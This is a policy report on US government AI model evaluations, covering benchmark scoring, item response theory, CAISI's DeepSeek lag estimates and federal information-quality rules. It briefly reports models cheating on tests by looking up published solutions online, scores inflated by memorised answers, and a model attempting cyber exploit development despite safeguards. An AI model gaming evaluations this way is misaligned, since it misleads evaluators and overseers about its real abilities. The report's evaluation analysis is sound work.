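# Making government AI model evaluations open to challenge and reproducible

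## What official AI evaluations are and who relies on them

An official evaluation is a test of an AI model's capabilities, security or safeguards carried out by or for a government body. Governments began building units for this work in 2023. The American unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Cabinet members and legislators quote the results, and CAISI advises the federal government's central purchasing agency. Few of these readers could repeat a test themselves, so their trust in a result should depend on how the evaluator ran the test, how much of it was published and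 who else has checked it.

### From a prompt to a score

An evaluator testing how well a model repairs software might include a task with a small calendar program that wrongly gives February 29 days in 2100 and a user's complaint about the error. The evaluator sends the model a prompt, which is text that describes the task. Because a language model only produces text, the evaluator places it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, instructions and a budget of steps or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Here, the scaffold might let the model open files, edit them and run commands for up to 50 steps.

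The model opens the file with the leap-year rule, which only checks whether the year divides by four. It rewrites the rule and submits the result. The evaluator then runs checks that the model has not seen. The model scores one if February 2100 now has 28 days, February 2000 still has 29, and the rest of the program works as before. Otherwise it scores zero. The scaffold saves every prompt, action and reply in a record called a transcript.

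A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. For example, a model that passes 120 of 200 software repair tasks scores 60%. SWE-bench Verified, which draws its tasks from real faults in open-source software, works roughly this way. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) reported that CAISI used it in its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The public benchmarks in that evaluation also included GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and AgentDojo, which measures how easily planted instructions can hijack a model while it performs a task.

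The score depends on more than the model. If the evaluator cuts the budget from 50 steps to 10, the model may run out of steps before it finds the faulty file, and the task counts as a failure even though the model could have done it. If the scaffold allows web searches, the model may find the published repair and copy it. CAISI's researchers have written an article about cheating of this kind. Chance also affects the score. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of all the repairs the evaluator might have chosen, the standard error of a 60% score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so a rival model that scores 63% may be no better.

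Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or filtering prompts and answers. Evaluators may test how well the safeguards work, or they may want them reduced or removed. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none so that it can thoroughly examine the underlying capabilities. A high score on hacking tasks from such a version shows what the model could do in the worst case, not what an ordinary customer could get the product to do.

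### Who carries out the evaluations

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. NIST (2023) presented the institute as part of the agency's response to an executive order on AI that the president had signed days before the announcement. In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda of understanding that gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

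President Trump repealed the executive order within hours of taking office in January 2025, but the institute continued to operate. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its conversion into CAISI. The unit kept testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted, although many had expected it to turn from safety towards faster development. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. The new terms cover testing before and after release and permit work in classified settings.

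The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Gold reported for CNN in *It feels like early COVID* that the White House had asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with an executive order the president was about to sign.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the president ordered executive agencies at the end of September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though its best-known evaluations carry the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its mandate, which includes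 unclassified testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, comparing American systems with those of adversaries, and looking for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. The mandate also includes helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Outsiders therefore have a reason to want to check CAISSI's rankings of American models against Chinese ones, since it also has the job of promoting the American side.

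CAISI is small, with a staff of roughly 30 according to Gold. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts it at $10 million a year, apparently excluding the loan. CAISI has also lost two directors since April 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left after four days that month, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

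Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect closeness to the president to bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Either way, CAISI has little formal power, because its agreements are voluntary and, as Transformer pointed out, no law requires federal agencies or AI companies to act on its findings.

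Its British counterpart opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It has about three times CAISI's staff and six to eight times its funding, depending on whether the loan is counted. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but it contributes to the work of British regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer compared the two institutes using the documents that developers publish with new models. In those for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic respectively credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. The comparison covers only what the companies chose to publish, so it may understate work that CAISI did in private. The two institutes have also run joint evaluations, one of a model before its release during the Biden administration and another of the Chinese model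 Kimi K3 in July 2026.

The European Commission has legal powers that both institutes lack. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's own documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause across the Union. The Commission may appoint independent experts to test the model and may demand access to it. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. An error in a Commission evaluation could therefore contribute to a legal penalty, whereas CAISI's errors cause harm by misleading people who believe them.

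### How results reach decisions

Federal purchasing is the most formal route. On 18 March 2026, CAISI announced a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the memorandum concerns USAi, a platform where civil servants can try AI models before their agencies buy them. GSA said that CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models on real federal tasks, and that the two will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Neither partner named a purchase that a CAISI result had decided. CAISI's influence here comes from the methods it recommends, so if it recommends a poor benchmark, many agencies may repeat the mistake.

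Politicians can use a result much sooner. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models against four American ones, and concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. A day later Lutnick cited it on the social network X as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Benchmark scores can support the claim that one model solved fewer tasks than another under stated conditions. CAISI's separate tests of security and censorship are more directly relevant to whether a model is dangerous. Benchmarks can't settle whether a given buyer should avoid foreign models, because that also depends on what the buyer wants to do, who hosts the model and what the alternatives cost.

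The finding also lost qualifications as it spread. MeriTalk, a government technology news service, quoted the report as placing DeepSeek behind "across almost every benchmark". Tom's Hardware reported that the American models had won all the tests, though it added that CAISI had not tested a newer model that DeepSeek had released that same week. The evaluation was still in use in June 2026, when Senator Ted Budd cited it in a footnote to a letter about CAISI (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He copied the letter to the Treasury Secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House chief of staff. By then CAISI had evaluated a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro.

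Official testing seems to have had less influence on the dispute over export controls in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for public release. The Commerce Department later used export controls to force the company to withdraw both Mythos and Fable, the public version, over concerns that users could get around their safeguards. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on it, but Transformer traced the decision to a contest among the president's advisers and concluded that the evaluations had little effect. Gold reported that Anthropic called the government's action overblown and without a basis in technical fact. The models eventually returned. An outsider cannot judge Anthropic's objection without knowing which test results, if any, officials had in front of them.

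Official findings have more influence in the debate over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, so legislators want to know early what it can do. Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, relied on the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3. The two institutes had found that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". Khanna asked how the Commerce Department would measure and reduce the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director. The finding is narrower than it may sound in a political letter, because it concerns what the model would attempt, not how often it succeeded. The institutes also labelled the assessment preliminary.

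### Four safeguards for a finding

Readers of an official evaluation need their own protection against the evaluator's mistakes. Four safeguards can provide it, and they apply to the evaluation's finding rather than to the model.

Disclosure means that the evaluator publishes what others need to judge the result, including the model version, the scaffold, the budget and the scoring rule. In the calendar example, a reader who has the transcript and knows about the 50-step limit can tell whether the model misunderstood leap years or ran out of steps.

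Reproduction means that a second team gets the same result, either from the original records or through new tests. Attempting this can expose a wrong setting, an arithmetic error or a lucky run. It usually requires the first team to disclose what it did.

Review before publication lets people outside the team comment while the evaluators can still change their methods or soften a conclusion. NIST seeks this kind of review for some of its guidance. In November 2026 it released a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using a model, and invited comments until 22 February 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). The draft covers how to run evaluations in general, so public comment on it will not show whether CAISI scored a particular model correctly.

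Correcting a published finding requires a way to challenge it and an evaluator who must answer. A developer might discover that the calendar checks reject a correct repair because it uses an unexpected date format. The discovery does little good if nobody at the agency has to consider it, or if the old score stays on the website.

### Why openness and secrecy both cause errors

Full openness would make all four safeguards easier, and in some fields governments come close to it. ABC News compared AI testing with the work of the US road-safety regulator, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. Carmakers who know about the wall still have to build a car that withstands it, whereas an AI model can pass a published test by memorising the answers. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so once the calendar task and its repair are online, both may end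 up in the training data. The model's score then rises even though it is no better at repairing software.

Evaluators use private benchmarks, whose tasks they withhold so that developers cannot train models on them. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Some material would also be dangerous to publish. The answer key to a benchmark on biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, and a transcript in which a model breaks into a computer system may contain a working attack.

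Withholding the tasks and transcripts can hide errors that change which model scores higher. Suppose model A correctly repairs 140 of the 200 programs and model B repairs 124, but faulty checks reject 24 of A's correct repairs and none of B's. The evaluator then reports 58% for A and 62% for B, so the weaker model ranks above the stronger one. Anyone with the tasks and transcripts could find the fault by reading A's failures. Someone who saw only the two percentages would have no reason to suspect it, and rerunning the evaluation with the same checks would produce the same wrong ranking.

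The problem grows when the body that designs the test also rules on the outcome. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that this leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch errors. Liu proposed bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. This would take some time and resources, but Liu did not ask the government to publish the tests.

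## How CAISI turns test runs into a published finding

On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. The gap was about two months according to DeepSeek's own figures, in which V4 Pro was roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. CAISI rated it similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

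CAISI estimated the lag in months indirectly, because no benchmark measures it. It chose a set of benchmarks, ran the models on them, combined the results into one score per model and compared the scores with release dates. A different choice at any of these steps could have changed the estimate.

### Choosing the benchmarks

CAISI listed nine benchmarks in five domains. The table gives its scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two American models.

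| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
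| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |

GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by 33 points or more on three benchmarks and by seven or fewer on the other six. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6, only a few months old, on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests. The eight-month figure would therefore tell someone little about which model to choose for mathematics. Anyone choosing a programming agent would want to know the results on PortBench, where a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language and hidden checks test the result.

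CAISI described PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 as uncontaminated, meaning that developers had not trained models on the tasks. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not released it. The ARC Prize Foundation withholds the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used, though a few outside parties may have seen them. DeepSeek's low scores on both benchmarks are consistent with the suspicion that its good results elsewhere come partly from memorised answers. A simpler explanation is that both benchmarks are hard enough to separate the models. GPT-5.5 scored at least 96% on every mathematics contest, so it had almost no room to pull ahead there.

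The widest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden string. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* described CAISI's work on V4 Pro as "private testing", but CAISI's July report on another Chinese model lists CTF-Archive as public. The challenges come from an open-source archive at Arizona State University, and the *CTF Archive* page on pwn.college (which CAISI called "pwn.challenge") links to its code repository. CAISI did not link to its selection of 285 in the July report, so outsiders can get the archive more easily than the exact test. Since the challenges were public, a lack of leaked answers cannot by itself explain why DeepSeek did so badly on them.

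### Running the models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model must choose the hardware and settings, and a mistake can lower the model's scores. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommended, including the maximum amount of reasoning. It then reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond. This makes a serious error in the basic setup unlikely, but GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so the match is only weak evidence that the tests requiring tools ran properly.

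For those tests, CAISI used a standard scaffold from Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. It set a budget of one million "weighted tokens" for PortBench and CTF-Archive, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the July report, gives the formula:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input grows quickly because an agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads 200,000 distinct input tokens, and resending the conversation brings total input to 10 million. The run uses 300,000 + 46,000 + 200,000 = 546,000 weighted tokens, which exceeds the SWE-bench Verified budget but is little more than half the PortBench budget. Applying the same limit to every model keeps the comparison fair. CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend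 to be lower than other evaluators', and named the budget, the scaffold and the system prompt as likely reasons.

DeepSeek's 32% score on CTF-Archive is partly an estimate. CAISI had results for only some of the challenges and used its statistical model to estimate the rest. It did not say how many challenges DeepSeek had attempted. The July report repeats the 32% without a margin of error, although it gives one for almost every other score.

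### Combining the scores

A simple average of percentages becomes misleading when models have taken different tests, because a low score may only mean that the tests were hard. CAISI instead used an approach based on item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. It treated AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is:

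p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A model with an ability of 1 would solve a task of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and a task of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. The fitting software finds the abilities and difficulties that best match the recorded successes and failures. If few models solve a task, the software gives it a high difficulty.

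This approach lets CAISI compare models that have not all taken the same tests, though with less certainty. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimated one model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and warned that this estimate had a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

CAISI converted the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. On this scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of four. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points:

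10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore about 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has about 93%. If DeepSeek has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has 61%, a difference of 51 points. A large difference in ability can almost disappear on an easy benchmark, because when DeepSeek has a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 has 99% and leads by only nine points.

The table's percentages give much smaller ratios. On PortBench, GPT-5.5's odds are about 4.5 times DeepSeek's. Averaging over easy and hard tasks can shrink the ratio this much. If DeepSeek had a 90% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and a 10% chance on each of the others, it would score 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would score about 80%, so its overall odds would be only four times DeepSeek's.

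SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain this way because its ratio is just 1.5. The formula can produce such a small ratio if nearly every task is either trivial or almost impossible for both models. Otherwise, DeepSeek is closer to GPT-5.5 at repairing software than its overall score implies.

The margins of error show which differences could be due to chance. CAISI gave 95% margins of ±28 points for both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points. GPT-5.5's lead is far larger than that, and the range for the odds ratio is about 11 to 18. CAISI also tested GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model, which scored 749 ± 46. DeepSeek's lead over it is 51 points, slightly less than the combined margin of √(28² + 46²), or about 54, so CAISI cannot tell from this evaluation which of the two is more capable.

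These margins do not account for CAISI's choice of weights. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight and split that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks, so ARC-AGI-2, the only listed test of abstract reasoning, counted as much as all the mathematics tests together.

Simple averages of the nine scores roughly show the effect. If every benchmark counts equally, GPT-5.5 averages 86.6% and DeepSeek 72.1%, a gap of about 14 points. If every domain counts equally, the averages are 83.1% and 63.1%, and the gap grows to 20 points. CAISI's fit used 16 benchmarks and a different formula, so the effect on its scores may be larger or smaller. Its rule is still reasonable, because otherwise an evaluator could shrink the American lead just by adding mathematics contests.

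### From points to months

CAISI plotted the fitted scores against the models' release dates and drew a straight line through each country's frontier models. In July it defined a frontier model as one with a higher estimated ability than any earlier model from that country. The lag is the time since American models reached the same score, shown as horizontal distance on the chart. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older, and that the American line was generally about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

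CAISI did not publish the slope of either line, but its findings allow a rough estimate for the American one. If GPT-5 was near 800 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 in late April 2026, the American frontier rose by about 54 points a month. At that rate, DeepSeek's margin of ±28 points equals about half a month in either direction.

The trend line adds more uncertainty because progress is uneven. GPT-5.5 scored 261 points above Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 11 weeks earlier, nearly twice the average pace. CAISI gave no range for the eight-month figure. In its July report, it shaded a 95% confidence band around each line to show which straight lines were compatible with the data. The bands help readers judge how uncertain the trend is, but CAISI still did not convert them into a range of months.

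### Why outsiders cannot refit the model

The fit starts from a grid with one row for each of 35 models and one column for each task. CAISI published benchmark averages for four of the models. These averages would help an outsider estimate those models' abilities if the task difficulties were known, because in this version of item response theory the estimate then requires only a model's weighted total. But the difficulties depend on how many of the 35 models solved each task, which CAISI has not published. An outsider would also need to know which tasks each model skipped.

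CAISI's formula treats each task as a success or a failure, but PortBench gives partial credit for the share of hidden checks that a program passes. CAISI left PortBench out of its cost comparison for this reason, but did not explain how it fitted the partial scores into the formula.

Task-level results would also let outsiders test whether a single ability score fairly summarizes a model's performance. As *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out, a model that fails easy tasks while solving much harder ones is behaving unexpectedly, even if its total score looks ordinary. CAISI's version of item response theory also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI said it chose this version for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance", but it did not publish the predictions.

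The small number of models is another reason to check the fit. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations under 18,000 conditions, using data from six common benchmarks. Older fitting methods sometimes failed on large benchmarks, while faster ones could rank models unreliably if there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread. CAISI's fit covered 35 models and a set of tasks that included 285 from CTF-Archive. The simulations do not show that CAISI's ranking is wrong, but CAISI did not name its fitting method, so readers cannot tell how far these problems apply.

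NIST itself argued in a 2026 paper on statistical models that estimates of task difficulty help people interpret evaluation results. In May, CAISI promised a fuller account of its method "in the near future" and a detailed description of PortBench later. It has kept publishing evaluations since then, including one on 17 September of the Chinese model GLM-5.3's hacking abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared that evaluation with their own tests at Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In early December, NIST's list of CAISI's updates included neither of the promised documents.

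### What CAISI disclosed in its other reports

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gave the main results as comparisons. For example, the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and cybersecurity. This seems to be a relative figure, though readers could easily take it for a difference of 20 percentage points. In the scores that CAISI listed in a later report, the best American model got 66.7% on SWE-bench Verified and DeepSeek V3.1 got 54.8%. That is a gap of about 12 points, but it means the American model solved about 22% more tasks.

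That later report was CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. CAISI published a short web page with scores on eight public benchmarks and referred readers to the DeepSeek report for most of its methods. It gave no overall ability score, lag in months or margins of error. Without margins, a reader might overestimate the significance of Kimi's lead on the SMT 2025 mathematics contest, where it scored 93.1% and GPT-5 scored 91.8%. The contest has 58 problems, so the lead is less than one problem.

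The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is 21 pages long and discloses much more about the test runs. CAISI tested a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. It reproduced Z.ai's results on two benchmarks to check that neither the compression nor CAISI's settings had lowered performance much. It also published the prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower, a larger gap than GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek on any mathematics contest in the May evaluation.

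In July, CAISI added standard errors for most individual scores, including those it had already published for DeepSeek and GPT-5.5. In the earlier table, GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek on PortBench is almost six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead on FrontierScience is about 1.3 times the standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Some of the May disclosures are missing from the July report. CAISI showed the overall ability scores only on a chart and did not explain how it had weighted the domains. It had also replaced ARC-AGI-2 with ExploitBench, a test of developing cyberattacks. (GLM-5.2's score on that benchmark is 21.4% in the July report and 24% in the joint assessment with UK AISI.)

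The change makes it hard to compare lags over time. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The lag might have shrunk from eight months to six because Chinese models improved, but removing ARC-AGI-2 could also have contributed, since it was one of DeepSeek's weakest benchmarks and had a fifth of the weight. In the simple averages used earlier, removing only that benchmark narrows GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek from 20 points to about 17.

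### What the critics said

The harshest attack on the September 2025 report came from Eric Hartford, who develops open models, including some without the usual refusals. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He argued that outsiders could not reproduce results from "secret benchmarks", that CAISI had left out other open models, and that it had given no method for its claim about cost.

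Hartford was right that outsiders could not repeat the private tests. CAISI's best reply is that public tests have errors too. When its researchers read transcripts from Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, they found that GPT-5 had looked up a solution online in three cases and another OpenAI model, o3, in one. NIST reported no such cases among the Chinese models tested. Relying only on public benchmarks could therefore have inflated the American models' scores. Hartford's objection also applies less to the V4 Pro evaluation, because seven of its nine listed benchmarks are public.

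CAISI did include another open model in 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss. In the scores CAISI listed that December, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks and lost only on the two hacking tests. But NIST's headline findings compared DeepSeek with the best American model. Hartford therefore overstated what was missing, but had a point about the emphasis.

The charge about costs is similar. NIST announced in 2025 that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI compared DeepSeek V3.1 with one smaller American model, explained why it chose that model and acknowledged the limits of the comparison. So CAISI described a method, but a single comparison cannot support a general claim about American and Chinese prices.

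The 2026 cost comparison was also narrow, covering only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI excluded American models that performed "significantly worse" than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost "significantly more" per token, without defining either threshold. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI counted only tasks that both models had solved, so the figures leave out what a customer would spend on failed attempts.

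The political objection is strongest against the way the government presented the 2025 results. In NIST's announcement, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". The report itself carried a disclaimer, which MeriTalk quoted, that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model". CAISI also called the results preliminary and acknowledged limits in its methods. Its 2026 page on V4 Pro had no statement from a politician and reported DeepSeek's cost advantage among the main findings. An agency that only wanted to promote American companies would have had little reason to present its results that way.

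CAISI also said that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which is a good safeguard against dropping tests on which DeepSeek did well. The safeguard would be stronger if CAISI had pointed to a dated public record of the commitment. It also doesn't rule out a biased choice at the start, because CAISI had already tested several Chinese models and knew where they tended to struggle.

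### Other estimates of the lag

The Decoder read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap between US and Chinese models, though CAISI's text does not claim this. The Decoder contrasted the chart with an independent index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the gap was fairly steady, and suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda." The online notes *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* describe the same chart as two lines with similar slopes and a Chinese lag of roughly six to nine months. Publishing the slopes would settle this disagreement.

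Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into its own index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI's eight-month estimate is close to that average, though Epoch's data end in December 2025, before V4 Pro. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). This figure is harder to compare with CAISI's because a percentage gap cannot be converted to months without knowing how fast the leading models are improving.

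Epoch AI's later estimate seems to conflict with CAISI's. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but most of the leading open models were Chinese.

Part of the difference may come from how an evaluator converts points to months. Epoch AI put the average gap at eight points on its index. In a separate analysis, it found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points is a lag of about seven months. The average lag would be closer to four months if the frontier had recently risen faster than its long-term trend, because the closed models would then have passed the open models' current scores more recently. Outsiders can look into this because Epoch AI publishes a score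 and a margin of error for every model in its index.

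## What US rules require of influential scientific information

Federal law sets standards for the information that US agencies publish, and these standards apply to CAISI's evaluations because CAISI is part of NIST. The main statute, the Information Quality Act of 2000, is a single section of a long spending bill. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Background on Data Quality Guidelines*, Representative Jo Ann Emerson added the section at the last moment, and Congress held no hearings or floor debate on it. The text is therefore almost the only evidence of what Congress intended.

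The act required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to write guidelines on the quality of the information those agencies disseminate. Each agency then had to write its own guidelines and give affected people a way to seek corrections. OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) set a basic standard for all such information and a stricter one for "influential" information. What CAISI has to disclose depends largely on which standard applies.

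### Quality and dissemination

The guidelines define quality as utility, objectivity and integrity. Utility is the usefulness of information to its intended users, including the public. For example, a figure for China's lag in months is more useful to a legislator than to a buyer who needs to know what a model will cost. Integrity here means security rather than honesty, so an agency protects the integrity of its test scores by preventing anyone from altering them without permission.

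Objectivity covers both substance and presentation. Information must be accurate, reliable and unbiased, and the agency must use sound statistical and research methods. The agency must also present the information clearly, completely and in proper context, so a correct number can still fail the standard. For example, NIST's 2025 claim that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than DeepSeek's was easy to misread.

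That figure appeared in an announcement, however, and the guidelines exclude press releases. They cover only information that an agency disseminates, which means distribution to the public that the agency initiates or sponsors. OMB also excluded:

- sharing within the government, or only with an agency's contractors and grantees
- replies to requests under the Freedom of Information Act and similar laws
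- correspondence with particular people or companies
- archival records, public filings and subpoenas
- adjudicative processes, in which an agency decides a matter involving specific parties

Opinions are outside the guidelines too, if the agency makes clear that they are only someone's opinion.

Someone could challenge the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation report, which carried a disclaimer about the superiority of any model, but the exclusion for press releases probably shields the announcement, in which Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". NIST's own guidelines word the exclusion more narrowly than OMB's, covering press releases and similar communications that give notice of information NIST has disseminated elsewhere. A release with a finding that appears nowhere else might therefore still count as dissemination.

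### Reproducing an analysis

An agency must disclose enough about the data and methods behind influential information for a qualified outsider to repeat the analysis. OMB requires the results to be "capable of being substantially reproduced", which means that an independent analyst who applied identical methods to the original or supporting data should get similar results, within an acceptable degree of imprecision.

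In the V4 Pro evaluation, the original data are the records of which models solved which tasks, and DeepSeek's ability score of 800 is an analytic result. An outsider with the records, the weights and the fitting method could try to recompute the reported figures. The standard does not require anyone to run DeepSeek's model again or to show that different tests lead to the same conclusion. Some commenters wanted OMB to require this kind of "confirmation", but OMB considered it too strict because an agency's analysis of a major regulation is often the only formal one. Agencies must make reproduction possible, but they do not have to reproduce each result before publishing it.

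The standard would therefore miss some serious errors. In the earlier example, where faulty checks rejected 24 of model A's correct repairs, an outsider who recomputed the scores from the recorded passes and failures would get the same wrong ranking. Finding the fault would require the tasks or transcripts, but OMB let agencies decide, in consultation with scientists, which original data the standard should cover. OMB urged caution because repeating some studies, such as those of radiation exposure after the Chernobyl accident or a clinical trial of an ineffective treatment, would be impractical or unethical. Neither reason applies to testing a downloadable model on a public benchmark, which anyone with enough computing power can repeat.

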